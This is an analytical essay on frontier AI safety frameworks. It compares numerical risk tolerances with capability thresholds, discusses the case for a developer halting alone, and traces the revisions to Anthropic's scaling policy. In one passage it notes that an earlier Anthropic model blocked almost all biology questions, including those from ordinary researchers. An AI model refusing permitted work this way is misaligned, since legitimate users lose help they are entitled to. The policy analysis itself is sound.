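Even with perfect estimates, someone would still have to decide how much harm to accept in exchange for a model's benefits. Maritime regulators used company revenue to measure how much benefit aviation produces for each death, then applied the same ratio to shipping. This method would work badly for AI because if a model helped scientists cure a disease, the developer's revenue might reflect very little of the benefit.

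Raman and colleagues say that no benefit can justify an intolerable risk, while Koessler and colleagues say that benefits should always count in setting the limit. These positions are compatible if benefits count only at that stage. A company that later finds its model over the limit could not justify exceeding it by arguing that the model is unusually useful. The first NIST draft was less strict because it let developers revise their thresholds when the expected benefits increased.

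A developer will also want a higher limit if good safeguards are expensive. The nuclear approach is to consider cost only in the band below the upper limit. Above that limit, the risk is unacceptable however much it would cost to reduce.

Whoever sets the limit must also decide which mistake is worse: releasing a dangerous model or holding back a harmless one. A stricter limit makes the first mistake rarer and the second more common. Some regulators are especially strict about large disasters. Under the Dutch nuclear limit, the probability of an accident that kills 10 people can be at most 1 in 100,000 per year. The maximum is 1 in 10 million for 100 deaths and 1 in a billion for 1,000 deaths. The acceptable probability therefore falls a hundredfold for every tenfold rise in deaths. A limit on expected deaths would reduce it only tenfold, because it treats one accident with 1,000 deaths as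 no worse than 100 accidents with 10 deaths each.

The number also depends on which harms it covers and over what period. US regulators used to set separate limits for debris, toxic gas and blast from rocket launches, each of 30 in a million. They replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three, which is about the same as the old limits added up. A limit on harm within 12 months would fit a company's yearly planning, but it could miss a biological weapon that takes several years to develop.

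### False precision and convenient estimates

One objection is that the numbers look more reliable than they are. An estimate of one in 40,000 can be mistaken for a measurement even if it is the average of six people's guesses. Supporters reply that the developer is guessing anyway, and that to produce a number it must at least say who would attack and how. There is also a precedent, since the US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks.

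Comparing a rough risk estimate with a limit works better when the estimate is a range rather than a single figure. If the whole range is on one side of the limit, the comparison is useful even though the estimate is rough. But if experts put the yearly chance of an attack between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10 million, the estimate doesn't show whether the risk is within a limit of 1 in 100,000, so the comparison can't settle whether to release the model.

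The incentive to produce low estimates is harder to deal with. A company that cannot change its limit can still lower its estimate, and outsiders may never notice because the estimate involves so many judgements. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the figures or require companies to use outside assessors. A company could also give each assessor only one step of an attack to estimate. For a biological weapon, separate assessors might consider how the attacker gets the idea, obtains the material, and grows, prepares and releases it.

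Splitting the work makes it harder for any one person to produce the total the company wants, but it does not remove a shared bias. If each of the five assessors underestimates the chance of success by 20%, the combined estimate will be only about a third of what it should be.

Some critics object to holding developers to a risk limit. They compare AI models to electricity, which has so many uses that no supplier could foresee them all or take responsibility for them. Koessler and colleagues accept that a limit cannot cover every consequence. They think a limit makes most sense for single events that cause large-scale harm, where no other company adapted the model and could be held responsible.

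### Informing decisions without determining them

Because the risk estimates are so unreliable, Koessler and colleagues would use a numerical limit mainly to help set capability thresholds, which developers can test more easily. Otherwise, they would treat the limit as one consideration among several. Two of them, Schuett and Anderljung, and other colleagues gave similar advice to the U.S. AI Safety Institute about its first draft, which made release depend on how the risk compared with the tolerance.

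This advice is sensible, but it weakens two of the best arguments for a numerical limit. If managers can set the limit aside, they no longer have to act on an estimate, and they will be most tempted to do so when a model is valuable. Koessler and colleagues would let a company keep a capability threshold that its own estimates suggest is too loose, if the capability has substantial benefits or the company has good reason to distrust the estimates. A company that wants to release a model can usually make one of those arguments.

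Their other, firmer suggestion is that a company whose model exceeded the limit would have to either notify its board or a regulator, who might have the power to veto the release, or run further tests, perhaps with outside evaluators. The estimate may be too unreliable to justify cancelling a model, but it is still a good reason for further review.

### Has anyone published a number?

As of late 2026, no developer or standards body appears to have published a full numerical tolerance. Stelling and colleagues examined 12 companies' frontier safety frameworks in December 2025 and found that none expressed the tolerance as severity multiplied by probability or explained how the company had set it.

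Some companies put numbers on severity. xAI refers to more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. But these definitions don't limit the probability of such a disaster, so a company that accepts a 1% chance could use the same definition as one that accepts a one-in-a-million chance.

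xAI has also published a limit on its model's behaviour. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), it aims to keep the model's answer rate on restricted biology and chemistry questions below 1 in 20. That is easy to test, but it says little about harm. At a rate of 1 in 20, someone who asked 20 times in different ways would have about a 64% chance of getting at least one answer, if the attempts were independent. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute had given xAI half marks for a fully numerical tolerance and the other four companies it scored none, so assessors may not agree on what counts as one.

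Pressure for better numbers continued in 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) urged Anthropic to replace its qualitative thresholds with "quantitative and risk-tied ones". In October, TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) described a confidential proposal for Congress that Politico had obtained. Its figures were over $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. These figures also describe the severity of the harm but not its likelihood.

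## The case for limits on capabilities instead

A practical reason to limit a model's abilities instead of its risk is that abilities are easier to test. A developer can give a model a hacking task and see whether it succeeds, but no test measures the yearly chance that someone will use the model to start a pandemic.

The clearest version of this argument is in the Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025). The Forum is an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It acknowledges that a limit on risk would be the most directly tied to harm, but thinks such a limit is hard to apply while developers have so little data on past failures. The Forum would use compute thresholds only as a first filter, because developers keep finding ways to produce dangerous capabilities with less compute.

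The Forum therefore treats capability thresholds as a compromise. It calls capabilities an "indirect proxy for risk" and concedes that they can fail to account for how people will use a model after release. It expects risk limits to be a more direct basis for decisions if reliable ways of estimating risk appear.

The argument is weaker before training, when the developer has to forecast the model's abilities instead of testing them. But forecasting harm is even harder, because it depends on a forecast of abilities. In the ransomware example, predicting how well the model could break into networks was only the first step in forecasting the harm.

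### From an ability to a decision

In the two-stage method in the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), the developer first sets an "enabling capability threshold", an ability that could lead to extreme harm if the developer released the model without extra safeguards. To find one, analysts can start with a disaster, such as a biological weapons attack, and work back to the tasks a model could help with, or they can start with a model's abilities and ask what someone could do with them. Meta's example of an enabling capability is "PhD level proficiency in biology".

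Once a model has the ability, the developer applies an "acceptable training or deployment threshold" to decide whether its protections are good enough. The developer considers the test results, how well the safeguards are expected to work, and how well society could cope with an attack.

This arrangement saves a company the effort of building defences against an ability that no model has yet, but the company still knows in advance what will make those defences necessary.

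However, the deployment threshold is a limit on the risk that remains after safeguards, and the Frontier Model Forum notes that some people call it a "residual risk threshold". The companies describe this limit only in general terms. OpenAI asks whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and Amazon asks whether they "appropriately mitigate" it. A company that uses capability thresholds therefore still has to decide how much risk is acceptable once a model reaches one.

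Companies also measure abilities against different baselines. OpenAI measures how much its models help with biological weapons relative to the tools available in 2021, while Meta counts only "net new" outcomes, which people could not achieve with existing tools, including other companies' models. A new model that only matches a rival's could therefore cross OpenAI's threshold without crossing Meta's. The Forum acknowledges that a moving baseline like Meta's lets risk rise gradually, but points out that a fixed one could hold back a careful developer while others go ahead.

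### The frameworks compared

Twelve companies had published frameworks by the time METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, released *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR, which introduced the idea of these frameworks in 2023, found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve. Nine companies gave conditions for halting a release and eight for halting development.

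Anthropic and OpenAI have issued new documents since then. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is still its main policy, but in May 2026 the company added the *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how it complies with Californian and European law. For Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, the table gives the versions METR compared in December 2025.

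None of METR's twelve companies is Chinese, although Zhipu.ai promised a framework at the Seoul summit. The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, a research institute, published a framework in July 2025 with Concordia AI, a Beijing safety organisation.

| Developer | Biological threshold | Cyber threshold | Stated acceptable risk | What crossing it stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Helps people with basic technical training make known weapons; replaces the rare experts needed for new ones | None in this policy | No figure | Neither training nor release by itself |
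| OpenAI | Helps novices make known weapons; helps experts make new ones, or does the whole job itself | Automates attacks on fairly well-defended targets; breaks into many well-defended critical systems without human help | No figure for probability | Release, until safeguards are sufficient; at the higher level, development too |
| Google DeepMind | Gives attackers with low to medium resources enough help to add expected harm "at severe scale" | Similar, for high-impact attacks | No figure | Possibly both |
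| Meta | Spreads known weapons to less skilled people, or more dangerous ones to skilled groups | Automates a break-in at a well-defended company | No figure | Both, at the highest level |
| xAI | Answers 1 in 20 or more restricted questions | Covers cyber weapons as a form of misuse | A limit on answers, not on harm | Release |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | "Yellow line" for early warning, "red line" for intolerable risk | The same two lines | No single figure for harm | Development, release or both, at the red line |

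Anthropic's two biological thresholds differ in who the attacker is. The first concerns people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree who want to make a known chemical or biological weapon. The second concerns a team with millions of dollars and several recent PhDs. A model crosses the second threshold if the team could use it in place of one of the few hundred specialists in the world who could help design a new weapon that might do at least as much damage as COVID-19.

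Anthropic lists its own plans alongside its recommendations for the whole industry, and the two sometimes differ. For models that could help with new weapons, it recommends that developers have security roughly at the fourth of RAND's five levels. For itself, it promises to extend its existing protections, which include filters and access controls, to more kinds of biological requests. It says it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations unilaterally.

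The policy also sets no level of hacking ability that would require further measures, though Anthropic tests its models' hacking abilities and puts safeguards on them. Anthropic handles legal requirements, such as California's, in separate documents.

OpenAI uses its lower threshold, called High, mainly to restrict release. A model that reaches it needs strong safeguards before release and suitable security during development. The higher threshold, Critical, also restricts training, because OpenAI requires safeguards during development whether or not it plans to release the model. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical hacking abilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released.

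OpenAI starts with automated tests with a pass mark set in advance. A low score can help rule out a dangerous ability, but a high score doesn't prove that the model has it, so the company then brings in experts and red teams. The final decision is a "holistic judgment". OpenAI also builds in a margin of safety, expressed in abilities instead of numbers. It treats any single round of testing as showing the least a model can do, since users may later find ways to get more out of it, and it has treated models as over a threshold when it could not show that they were under it.

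Google DeepMind's wording is unusual because "expected harm" is a term suited to a risk limit. To apply it literally, the company would have to estimate probability and severity, then decide how much expected harm counts as severe. It gives no figure, so in practice its threshold depends on judgement, as the others do.

### Which frameworks rule out a release

A prohibited capability profile must include both a dangerous ability and a missing protection. OpenAI has the clearest one, which rules out deploying a model with High capabilities until the company has sufficiently minimised the risk. Meta's is also clear. The company promises to stop development if a model reaches Meta's critical level and the company cannot reduce the risk.

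Both companies define the missing protection loosely, so each can decide that its safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI can also relax its requirements if a competitor releases a similar model without comparable safeguards. According to the Frontier Model Forum, OpenAI must then confirm that relaxing them doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change, and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

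Google DeepMind has a weaker version. METR counts it among the companies with conditions for halting both release and development, but Google says its adoption of its own protocols may depend on whether others adopt similar ones. The Shanghai laboratory's red line calls for suspending development or release. xAI's limit on answers covers only half of a profile, since a weak model could exceed it and a very capable one could stay within it.

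Anthropic no longer has a general rule of this kind. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, its first policy committed it to pause if it could not protect its next level of models, but it dropped that commitment in February 2026. It now firmly promises to delay only if it has a clear lead over its competitors, or if it has strong evidence that all its leading competitors can show that their models are safe, in which case it has to match them.

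Both promises apply only to models that can automate AI research or greatly speed it up. A model that could help design a new biological weapon but lacked those abilities would not trigger either promise. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases.

### Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2

Two of Anthropic's decisions in the autumn of 2026 show how a company applies these thresholds. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September and, in its *System Card* (2026), treated the model as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons but not with new ones. The main reason was that Opus 5.5 performed only a little differently from an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5.1, and still had several of the weaknesses that had kept that model below the threshold for new weapons. Anthropic held its judgement about Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty".

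Claude Mythos 5.2 followed in November. Anthropic had asked people to work on difficult scientific problems with the model's help. One problem involved bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria and not people, and another involved rare-earth metals. The results appear in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review by Mowshowitz (2026), a commentator who covers each major release.

The model saved people a lot of time. Thirteen of the 16 participants in the bacteriophage exercise and 14 of the 16 in the rare-earth exercise said they could not have finished within 16 hours without it. Graders estimated that producing the same reports without the model would have taken 15 working days. For reports produced with Opus 5.5, which is less than two months older, the estimate was 8.4 days.

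The quality of the work was much less impressive. No report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the highest-rated one came from a team that already had expertise in bacteriophages. The model cited papers that were only loosely relevant and presented small variations on existing work as new ideas. Anthropic concluded that it was very good at reviewing literature and analysing data but poor at judging which technical details mattered.

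Those results support the decision, given how Anthropic worded the threshold. A model that can process a month's reading in an afternoon can save an expert time, but it cannot replace the expert if it cannot identify which ideas will work. A threshold based on how much faster a team could work might have led to a different decision.

The decision affected how Anthropic released the model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two versions of the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable 5.2, which has strong biological and cyber safeguards. Organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos 5.2, which is more permissive. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, an earlier model in the series, it blocked almost all biology questions, including those from ordinary researchers.

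If Mythos 5.2 had crossed the threshold for new weapons, the policy would have required Anthropic to apply protections to a wider range of biological requests and to advise policymakers on detecting the most worrying threats. It would not have required Anthropic to withhold the model. Anthropic had already given Opus 5.5 "expanded biological safeguards", so some of the extra protection was probably in place.

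Mowshowitz agreed with the decision on Mythos 5.2 but doubted that the same method would give warning of a sudden jump. Each new model does a little better than the last, and Anthropic then decides whether the improvement crosses a threshold. Nobody outside the company knows what score would be enough. Mowshowitz also expected someone to eventually find a way around the models' weaknesses.

That could happen without a new model. A group might write software that has several copies of the model check each other's ideas and discard the bad ones. Some teams in Anthropic's exercise had trouble with the tools around the model, so better tools alone might have improved their results. Naming a score in advance would answer part of Mowshowitz's complaint. If Anthropic said that a feasibility score of 6 would cross the threshold, outsiders could see how close each model came. Naming a score would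 not help if the score jumped from 3 to 8 in one step.

Trials with people are also slow and expensive to repeat. MCNAIR reviewed the public evidence on Mythos 5.1 and noted how much the assessment depended on such trials. As far as MCNAIR knew, the newest automated test for this threshold dated from May 2026. If a company releases a model every month or two, its best evidence may be about the previous model.

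A developer can also misjudge its protections. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, August 2026) describes a gap that Anthropic had disclosed in its own risk report. The filters had been off for 11 months in exchanges between its models and contractors, and the company downgraded its February verdict. A contractor is much less likely than a random user to be planning an attack, so the added risk may have been small. But the policy relies on those filters, and they did not cover everyone using the models.

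### How outsiders scored the frameworks

Stelling and colleagues graded the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria cover four areas: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governing the whole process. The companies scored between 8% and 35%. A company that matched the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%, so companies could improve a lot by adopting each other's practices. Besides the missing risk tolerance figures noted above, one of the most common gaps was the lack of a capability threshold at which the company would pause development.

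The scoring criteria favour numerical limits because older industries use them, so a company loses marks if it chose capability thresholds because it distrusts risk estimates. The lack of pause thresholds is a more serious criticism, since a company doesn't need to estimate any probability to name a capability that would make it stop.

For its July 2025 index, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, had a panel of outside experts grade seven companies on 33 indicators covering the companies' conduct as well as their frameworks. Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+, followed by OpenAI with a C and Google DeepMind with a C−. xAI and Meta each got a D.

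xAI's half marks for a numerical tolerance did little for its overall grade, while Anthropic came top without any. A company can publish a number and still do badly on most other aspects of safety. Both assessments also predate Anthropic's 2026 rewrite, in which it removed its general commitment to pause, so its scores describe a stricter policy than the one now in force.

### The risk behind a capability threshold

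The main weakness of a capability threshold is that it doesn't show how much risk the company is accepting. If the model in the ransomware example had attracted 30 new gangs instead of two, the added harm would have been $230 million a year instead of $34 million. A test of the model's hacking ability would have given the same result in both cases.

The vague wording of the thresholds adds to the problem. A model might raise a novice's chance of making a weapon from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 5,000, or to 1 in 10, and someone could call either increase "significant" help. Two companies with almost identical thresholds could therefore accept very different risks.

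A company can also change the wording of a threshold without revealing whether it now accepts more risk. In the version of its policy that METR compared, Anthropic's higher threshold concerned help for the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. Version 3.4 refers to replacing scarce experts. Anthropic (2026) revised the threshold in May 2026 "to better track the threat model of concern". The new wording is more specific about what the model would have to do and may well be an improvement, but nobody can tell from the two texts which one allows the more dangerous model.

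Defenders of capability thresholds reply that a risk figure would be no more transparent, because outsiders would have to trust the guesses behind it. Outsiders can at least repeat a test of whether a model makes novices better at laboratory work, and argue about the result. A company can also set the threshold low, so that protections take effect well before the ability becomes dangerous.

This reply works well for deciding when to add protections. It is less convincing for deciding whether those protections are good enough to release the model, because the company has to judge the remaining risk at that stage anyway. OpenAI says it already estimates the probability and severity of harm from biological and cyber misuse. It could publish the limit it compares those estimates with and still keep its capability thresholds.

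## Whether one developer should halt while others continue

A developer may find that it can't make a model safe enough while its rivals are about to train something similar. If it stops and they continue, it gives up the model without preventing the danger. In 2023, Anthropic promised to pause if its protections were not ready for its next models. It withdrew the promise in February 2026, mainly because it could not count on other companies to pause too.

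### Halting whatever rivals do

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the policy as a public promise not to train or release any model that could cause a catastrophe until the company has measures to keep the risk acceptable. The launch announcement, quoted in *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit*, gave terrorists making biological weapons as one example of the danger.

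Anthropic's policy grouped protections into AI Safety Levels. Level 3, for example, mainly dealt with models that could help people with modest skills and resources make chemical or biological weapons. The policy required Anthropic to pause if its models were about to reach the abilities that called for the next level and it did not have that level's protections.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research non-profit in Berkeley, asked for something similar when it commented on NIST's first draft. Its *Request for Comments on the AISI Draft Document* (2024) called for developers to describe "red lines" at which they would halt development or limit deployment. These red lines were to be "firm commitments" based on specific tests of a model's abilities. MIRI also wanted numerical limits, and gave the example of a promise not to deploy a model in a way that had more than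 a 1-in-1,000 chance of leading to over 1,000 deaths.

MIRI made no exception for a developer whose rivals continue. It also thought that uncertainty "often calls for greater caution", so a developer that could not tell whether its model exceeded the risk tolerance would have a reason to hold the model back.

A limit that a company may set aside when its competitors continue would rarely stop it, because companies tend to reach their limits while they are racing each other. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a LessWrong post defending Anthropic's 2026 policy change, similarly complained that a company has not committed to pausing if it can change its commitment at any time.

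Halting also warns others of the danger, and a company that gives up months of revenue is easier to believe than one that calls its technology dangerous in a report and keeps selling it. Outsiders can see that the company has stopped without understanding its biology tests. GovAI thought a pause by Anthropic would have been a "credible signal" and might have moved others to act. It did not expect the same reaction if Anthropic reported that the risk was unacceptable but released the model anyway.

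The promise seems to have produced better protections, too. Holden Karnofsky helped METR develop the idea of these policies in 2023, then joined Anthropic and led the 2026 rewrite. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he writes that Anthropic's researchers prioritized filters against dangerous requests largely because of pressure from the policy. The filters needed work from many departments with other priorities, and he believes the company would have achieved less without something like the policy. But he gives most of the credit to having a public goal that managers would be embarrassed to miss. If he is right, a company could get much of the benefit without promising to halt.

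### The exceptions in the early versions

METR's original proposal for these policies allowed a developer to continue past its limit if it thought that other developers' work was unacceptably dangerous and it had tried everything else, including pressing hard for regulation. The developer would then have to tell its employees, its board and governments that its own work was no longer safe.

Anthropic's first policy had a narrower exception. GovAI found that the company could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for instance if a reckless bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help prevent it. The second version, from October 2024, let Anthropic lower its protections if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic promised that it would then put significant effort into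 persuading the US government to act.

The wider exception left little of the original promise, because it applied if any one of the several companies building models of similar ability was careless, and Anthropic would decide whether one was. But the exception was in a footnote, and many people thought the promise was binding. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reported hearing Anthropic employees say it was on more than a dozen occasions.

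Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for that impression, but says that a long voluntary pause was never a core aim of these policies. Commenters replied by quoting an earlier piece in which he wrote that companies would "delay AI deployment and/or development" if they needed time to prepare protections. The same piece suggested an escape clause, so both sides could find support in it.

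Anthropic could also change what a safety level required. In May 2025 it applied its Level 3 protections for the first time, to Claude Opus 4. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a critical post from the time, noted that the company's testers had found that the model might help novices build biological weapons. In the same month, Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders from the list of thieves that Level 3 security had to stop. It explained that the danger came from many people getting an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a trick that defeats the filters than through theft. The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic made it just as the requirement was taking effect.

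| Version | When Anthropic would halt | What it said about rivals |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | If it lacked the protections for the next safety level | It could loosen its rules only in an extreme emergency |
| 2.0 to 2.2, October 2024 to May 2025 | As before | It could lower its protections if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent ones |
| 3.0, February 2026 | No general promise; it would delay in two situations | Both situations depend on what rivals are doing |
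| 3.1 to 3.4, April to July 2026 | As in 3.0, with a statement that it remains free to pause at any time | As in 3.0 |

### The argument against a lone halt

Anthropic gave up the general promise because it saw a collective action problem, in which everyone would be safer if all acted together but one party acting alone achieves little. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), Anthropic argues that if one company paused while others went ahead with weak safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The careful company would lose its ability to do safety research, and the world might be less safe than if it had continued.

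Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Karnofsky wrote that it is not good to get "responsible actors to unilaterally slow down when others won't".

The argument depends on four premises:

- The danger to society depends on all developers together.
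- Rivals are so close behind that one developer's halt would delay the danger only briefly.
- Rivals would not follow its example, and governments would not make them.
- The developer that halts would lose its ability to reduce the danger.

The danger of misuse depends largely on all developers, because a criminal needs only one model and can choose the one with the weakest safeguards. A careful developer therefore doesn't protect anyone just by staying ahead, since the criminal can use a careless rival's model whether or not the careful developer halts. A lone halt makes the world less safe only if the developer would otherwise have used its position to reduce the danger, such as by inventing better safeguards or helping people defend themselves.

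### How far behind the rivals are

How much harm a halt prevents depends heavily on the developer's lead. In the ransomware example, the model would have added $8.2 million of harm a year if the developer had released it at the first attempt. Withholding it would prevent about $2 million of harm if a rival were three months behind with an equally dangerous model, and more than $16 million if the rival were two years behind. The longer lead would also give the developer two years to improve its safeguards.

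Anthropic's policy contains no estimate of this lead. Karnofsky describes some companies as "not terribly far behind the frontier" but does not name them. Without a figure, an outsider can't tell whether a halt would have gained weeks or years. Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared, in which one company pauses and others rush ahead, had "not yet arisen" when it withdrew the promise.

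The length of the halt matters as much as the lead. A company that is three months ahead can stop for six weeks to repair its filters and still be ahead. But the old policy seemed to require much longer halts. Karnofsky says people generally took its higher safety levels to require protecting models against theft by government-backed hackers. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that models would reach the abilities that triggered those levels within two years. He saw no plausible way to build that protection in time without pausing development, perhaps for years, or prioritizing security so heavily that the effect would be similar.

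Anthropic made the same point using the fifth and highest of RAND's security levels. RAND calls this level "currently not possible" and thinks reaching it would probably require help from the national security community. This is a good argument against promising to wait for protection that no company can build alone, but not against a shorter halt for work that a company can finish. Anthropic could have kept a promise to halt for as long as its lead lasted.

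### Whether rivals would follow

Other companies have copied Anthropic before. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of its first policy, and that some companies later added filters like its own to guard against biological weapons. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive gives part of the reason. When new employees join because of one of Anthropic's responsible practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that after a few have done so, those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice.

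None of this required a rival to stop training a model. A policy document costs very little and a filter costs somewhat more, but a company that halted for long could lose its place in the market. Karnofsky does not believe any leading company would slow down significantly by itself because of a policy like this.

Karnofsky disagrees with the common comparison of the AI race to a prisoner's dilemma, in which all sides would rather stop together than race, but each does better by continuing whatever the others do. He thinks some companies close behind the leaders would treat a pause as "an opportunity rather than a warning". If he is right, offering to stop if they stop would not tempt them.

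Some rivals might be willing to slow down. According to Semafor, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind suggested in early 2026 that no company could slow down alone without regulators. Two companies that feel unable to slow down alone might stop together if each could trust the other. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, December 2026) has a section headed "OpenAI Also Wants to Pace". Saying this is much easier than giving up a model, but it makes Karnofsky's view harder to apply to the whole industry. One company that refuses to slow down could still defeat the others' efforts if it is close enough behind them.

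A halt might also persuade governments. Anthropic had hoped to use each threshold to show what its models could do and ask governments to require protections from everyone, but its evidence fell into a "zone of ambiguity". By early 2026 its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, though the tests could not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial, but the results were also ambiguous, and by the time such a study ends, more powerful models exist.

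Karnofsky thinks that a lone slowdown in these conditions would look like a false alarm and might do more harm than good. Supporters of a halt can answer that a warning that requires sacrifice is most useful when the evidence is unclear, since clear evidence would persuade people without it. Both sides are predicting how politicians would react, and neither can cite a real case. Karnofsky objects to promising a lone pause in advance, but he allows that pausing alone to "sound the alarm" could someday be Anthropic's best option, depending on the evidence and the politics at the time.

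### What the halting developer loses

Whether Anthropic would lose the ability to do safety research, as it claims, depends on whether it stops releasing models or stops training them. A company that finishes a model but doesn't release it can still study it, although the model earns nothing and someone may steal it. A company that stops training can study the models it already has. Those would still be among the most advanced for the first few months, and the research would become less relevant only as rivals moved ahead.

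The company would also lose influence over the rest of the industry. Amodei says that setting an example works best for the leading company but still works "to some extent" for others. He also says that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. If so, Anthropic has already lost some of its position and can still do useful work. A halt of several years would be harder to survive, because the company would have to keep paying its researchers while customers moved to other models.

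The people making the argument also have a financial interest in it. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* found it astonishing that so few readers had mentioned how much Anthropic's leaders stood to gain from its success. That interest is a reason to want the figures the argument lacks, especially on how close the rivals are, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

In November 2026, Amodei still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not be first to build powerful AI, that the technology has great benefits, and that companies can build it safely. He added that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop", and he made no exception for the case where rivals continue. But a company could exceed its risk tolerance with one model long before its chief executive concluded that nobody could build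 AI safely.

### What Anthropic put in place of the promise

In version 3.0, Anthropic separated what it will do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It will keep its existing protections whatever happens. It now recommends the stronger measures for all developers, and will follow them alone only in certain conditions. GovAI points out that Anthropic used to start from strong protections and could lower them if rivals had weaker ones, whereas now it starts from weaker protections and will raise them if rivals do or if it has a clear lead.

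The conditions are in an appendix on competitors. The promises to delay apply only to models that can automate or greatly speed up AI research. If Anthropic is ahead, its promise lasts only as long as it believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic also makes a promise about safety measures in general. If a competitor has a clearly better one that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay a model to do so.

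Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to know whether these conditions apply. It promises to delay only when it has clear or strong evidence about its competitors, so it can continue when it is unsure. It can also continue if two companies are level and one of them is careless, which was Anthropic's original concern.

Anthropic also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of nonbinding goals that it grades itself on. By April 2026 it had met two of them by launching some ambitious security research projects and completing an internal report on its data retention policies. In October it said it might need to address the pace of research as well as dangerous releases, and it plans to produce a policy framework on this by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

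No later version of the policy restored the general promise to pause. In version 3.1, Anthropic clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought fit. It used that freedom for a six-week delay, which Johnson (2026) reported in November in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. According to Anthropic, version 3.4, from July, was still the latest on 2 December.

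### Risk Reports and the rivals' baseline

The main replacement for the promise is a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all of Anthropic's released models and some that it uses only internally. For every threat, the company has to assess the risk remaining after its safeguards. It also has to give an overall assessment and explain whether the benefits justify the risk. It promises to say when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the risk from rivals' models.

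Anthropic can use that comparison to justify going ahead. If it thinks the industry's total risk is high and relies partly on marginal risk, with rival models as the baseline, the report must cover four more subjects:

- how its models and protections compare with its competitors'
- how the comparison affected its decision
- what good comes from continuing
- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation

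Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, normally approve each Risk Report. If marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps govern the company, must approve the report too. This makes it harder for two executives to excuse a dangerous model by pointing to a competitor. But Anthropic doesn't produce a Risk Report for every new model, so the board and the trust might not always vote before a release.

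An example shows why such comparisons need a check. Suppose six developers have the $10 million tolerance from the ransomware example, and each compares its model with the most dangerous one already on sale. The first model adds $4 million a year to the harm expected from gangs using existing tools. Doubling that for the margin of safety gives $8 million, so the model passes. The second model is slightly more useful to gangs and adds another $4 million compared with the first, so it passes too.

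Once the third model is on sale, the total added harm is $12 million a year, which is over the limit every developer set. After the sixth, it is $24 million, even though no developer has broken a rule. Raising the tolerance to $100 million would not help, because each developer could then add up to $50 million, and three models that added $40 million each would bring the total to $120 million. If the developers had instead measured added harm against the tools that existed before any of the models, the figure for the second model would have been $8 million, or $16 million after doubling, and the model would have failed.

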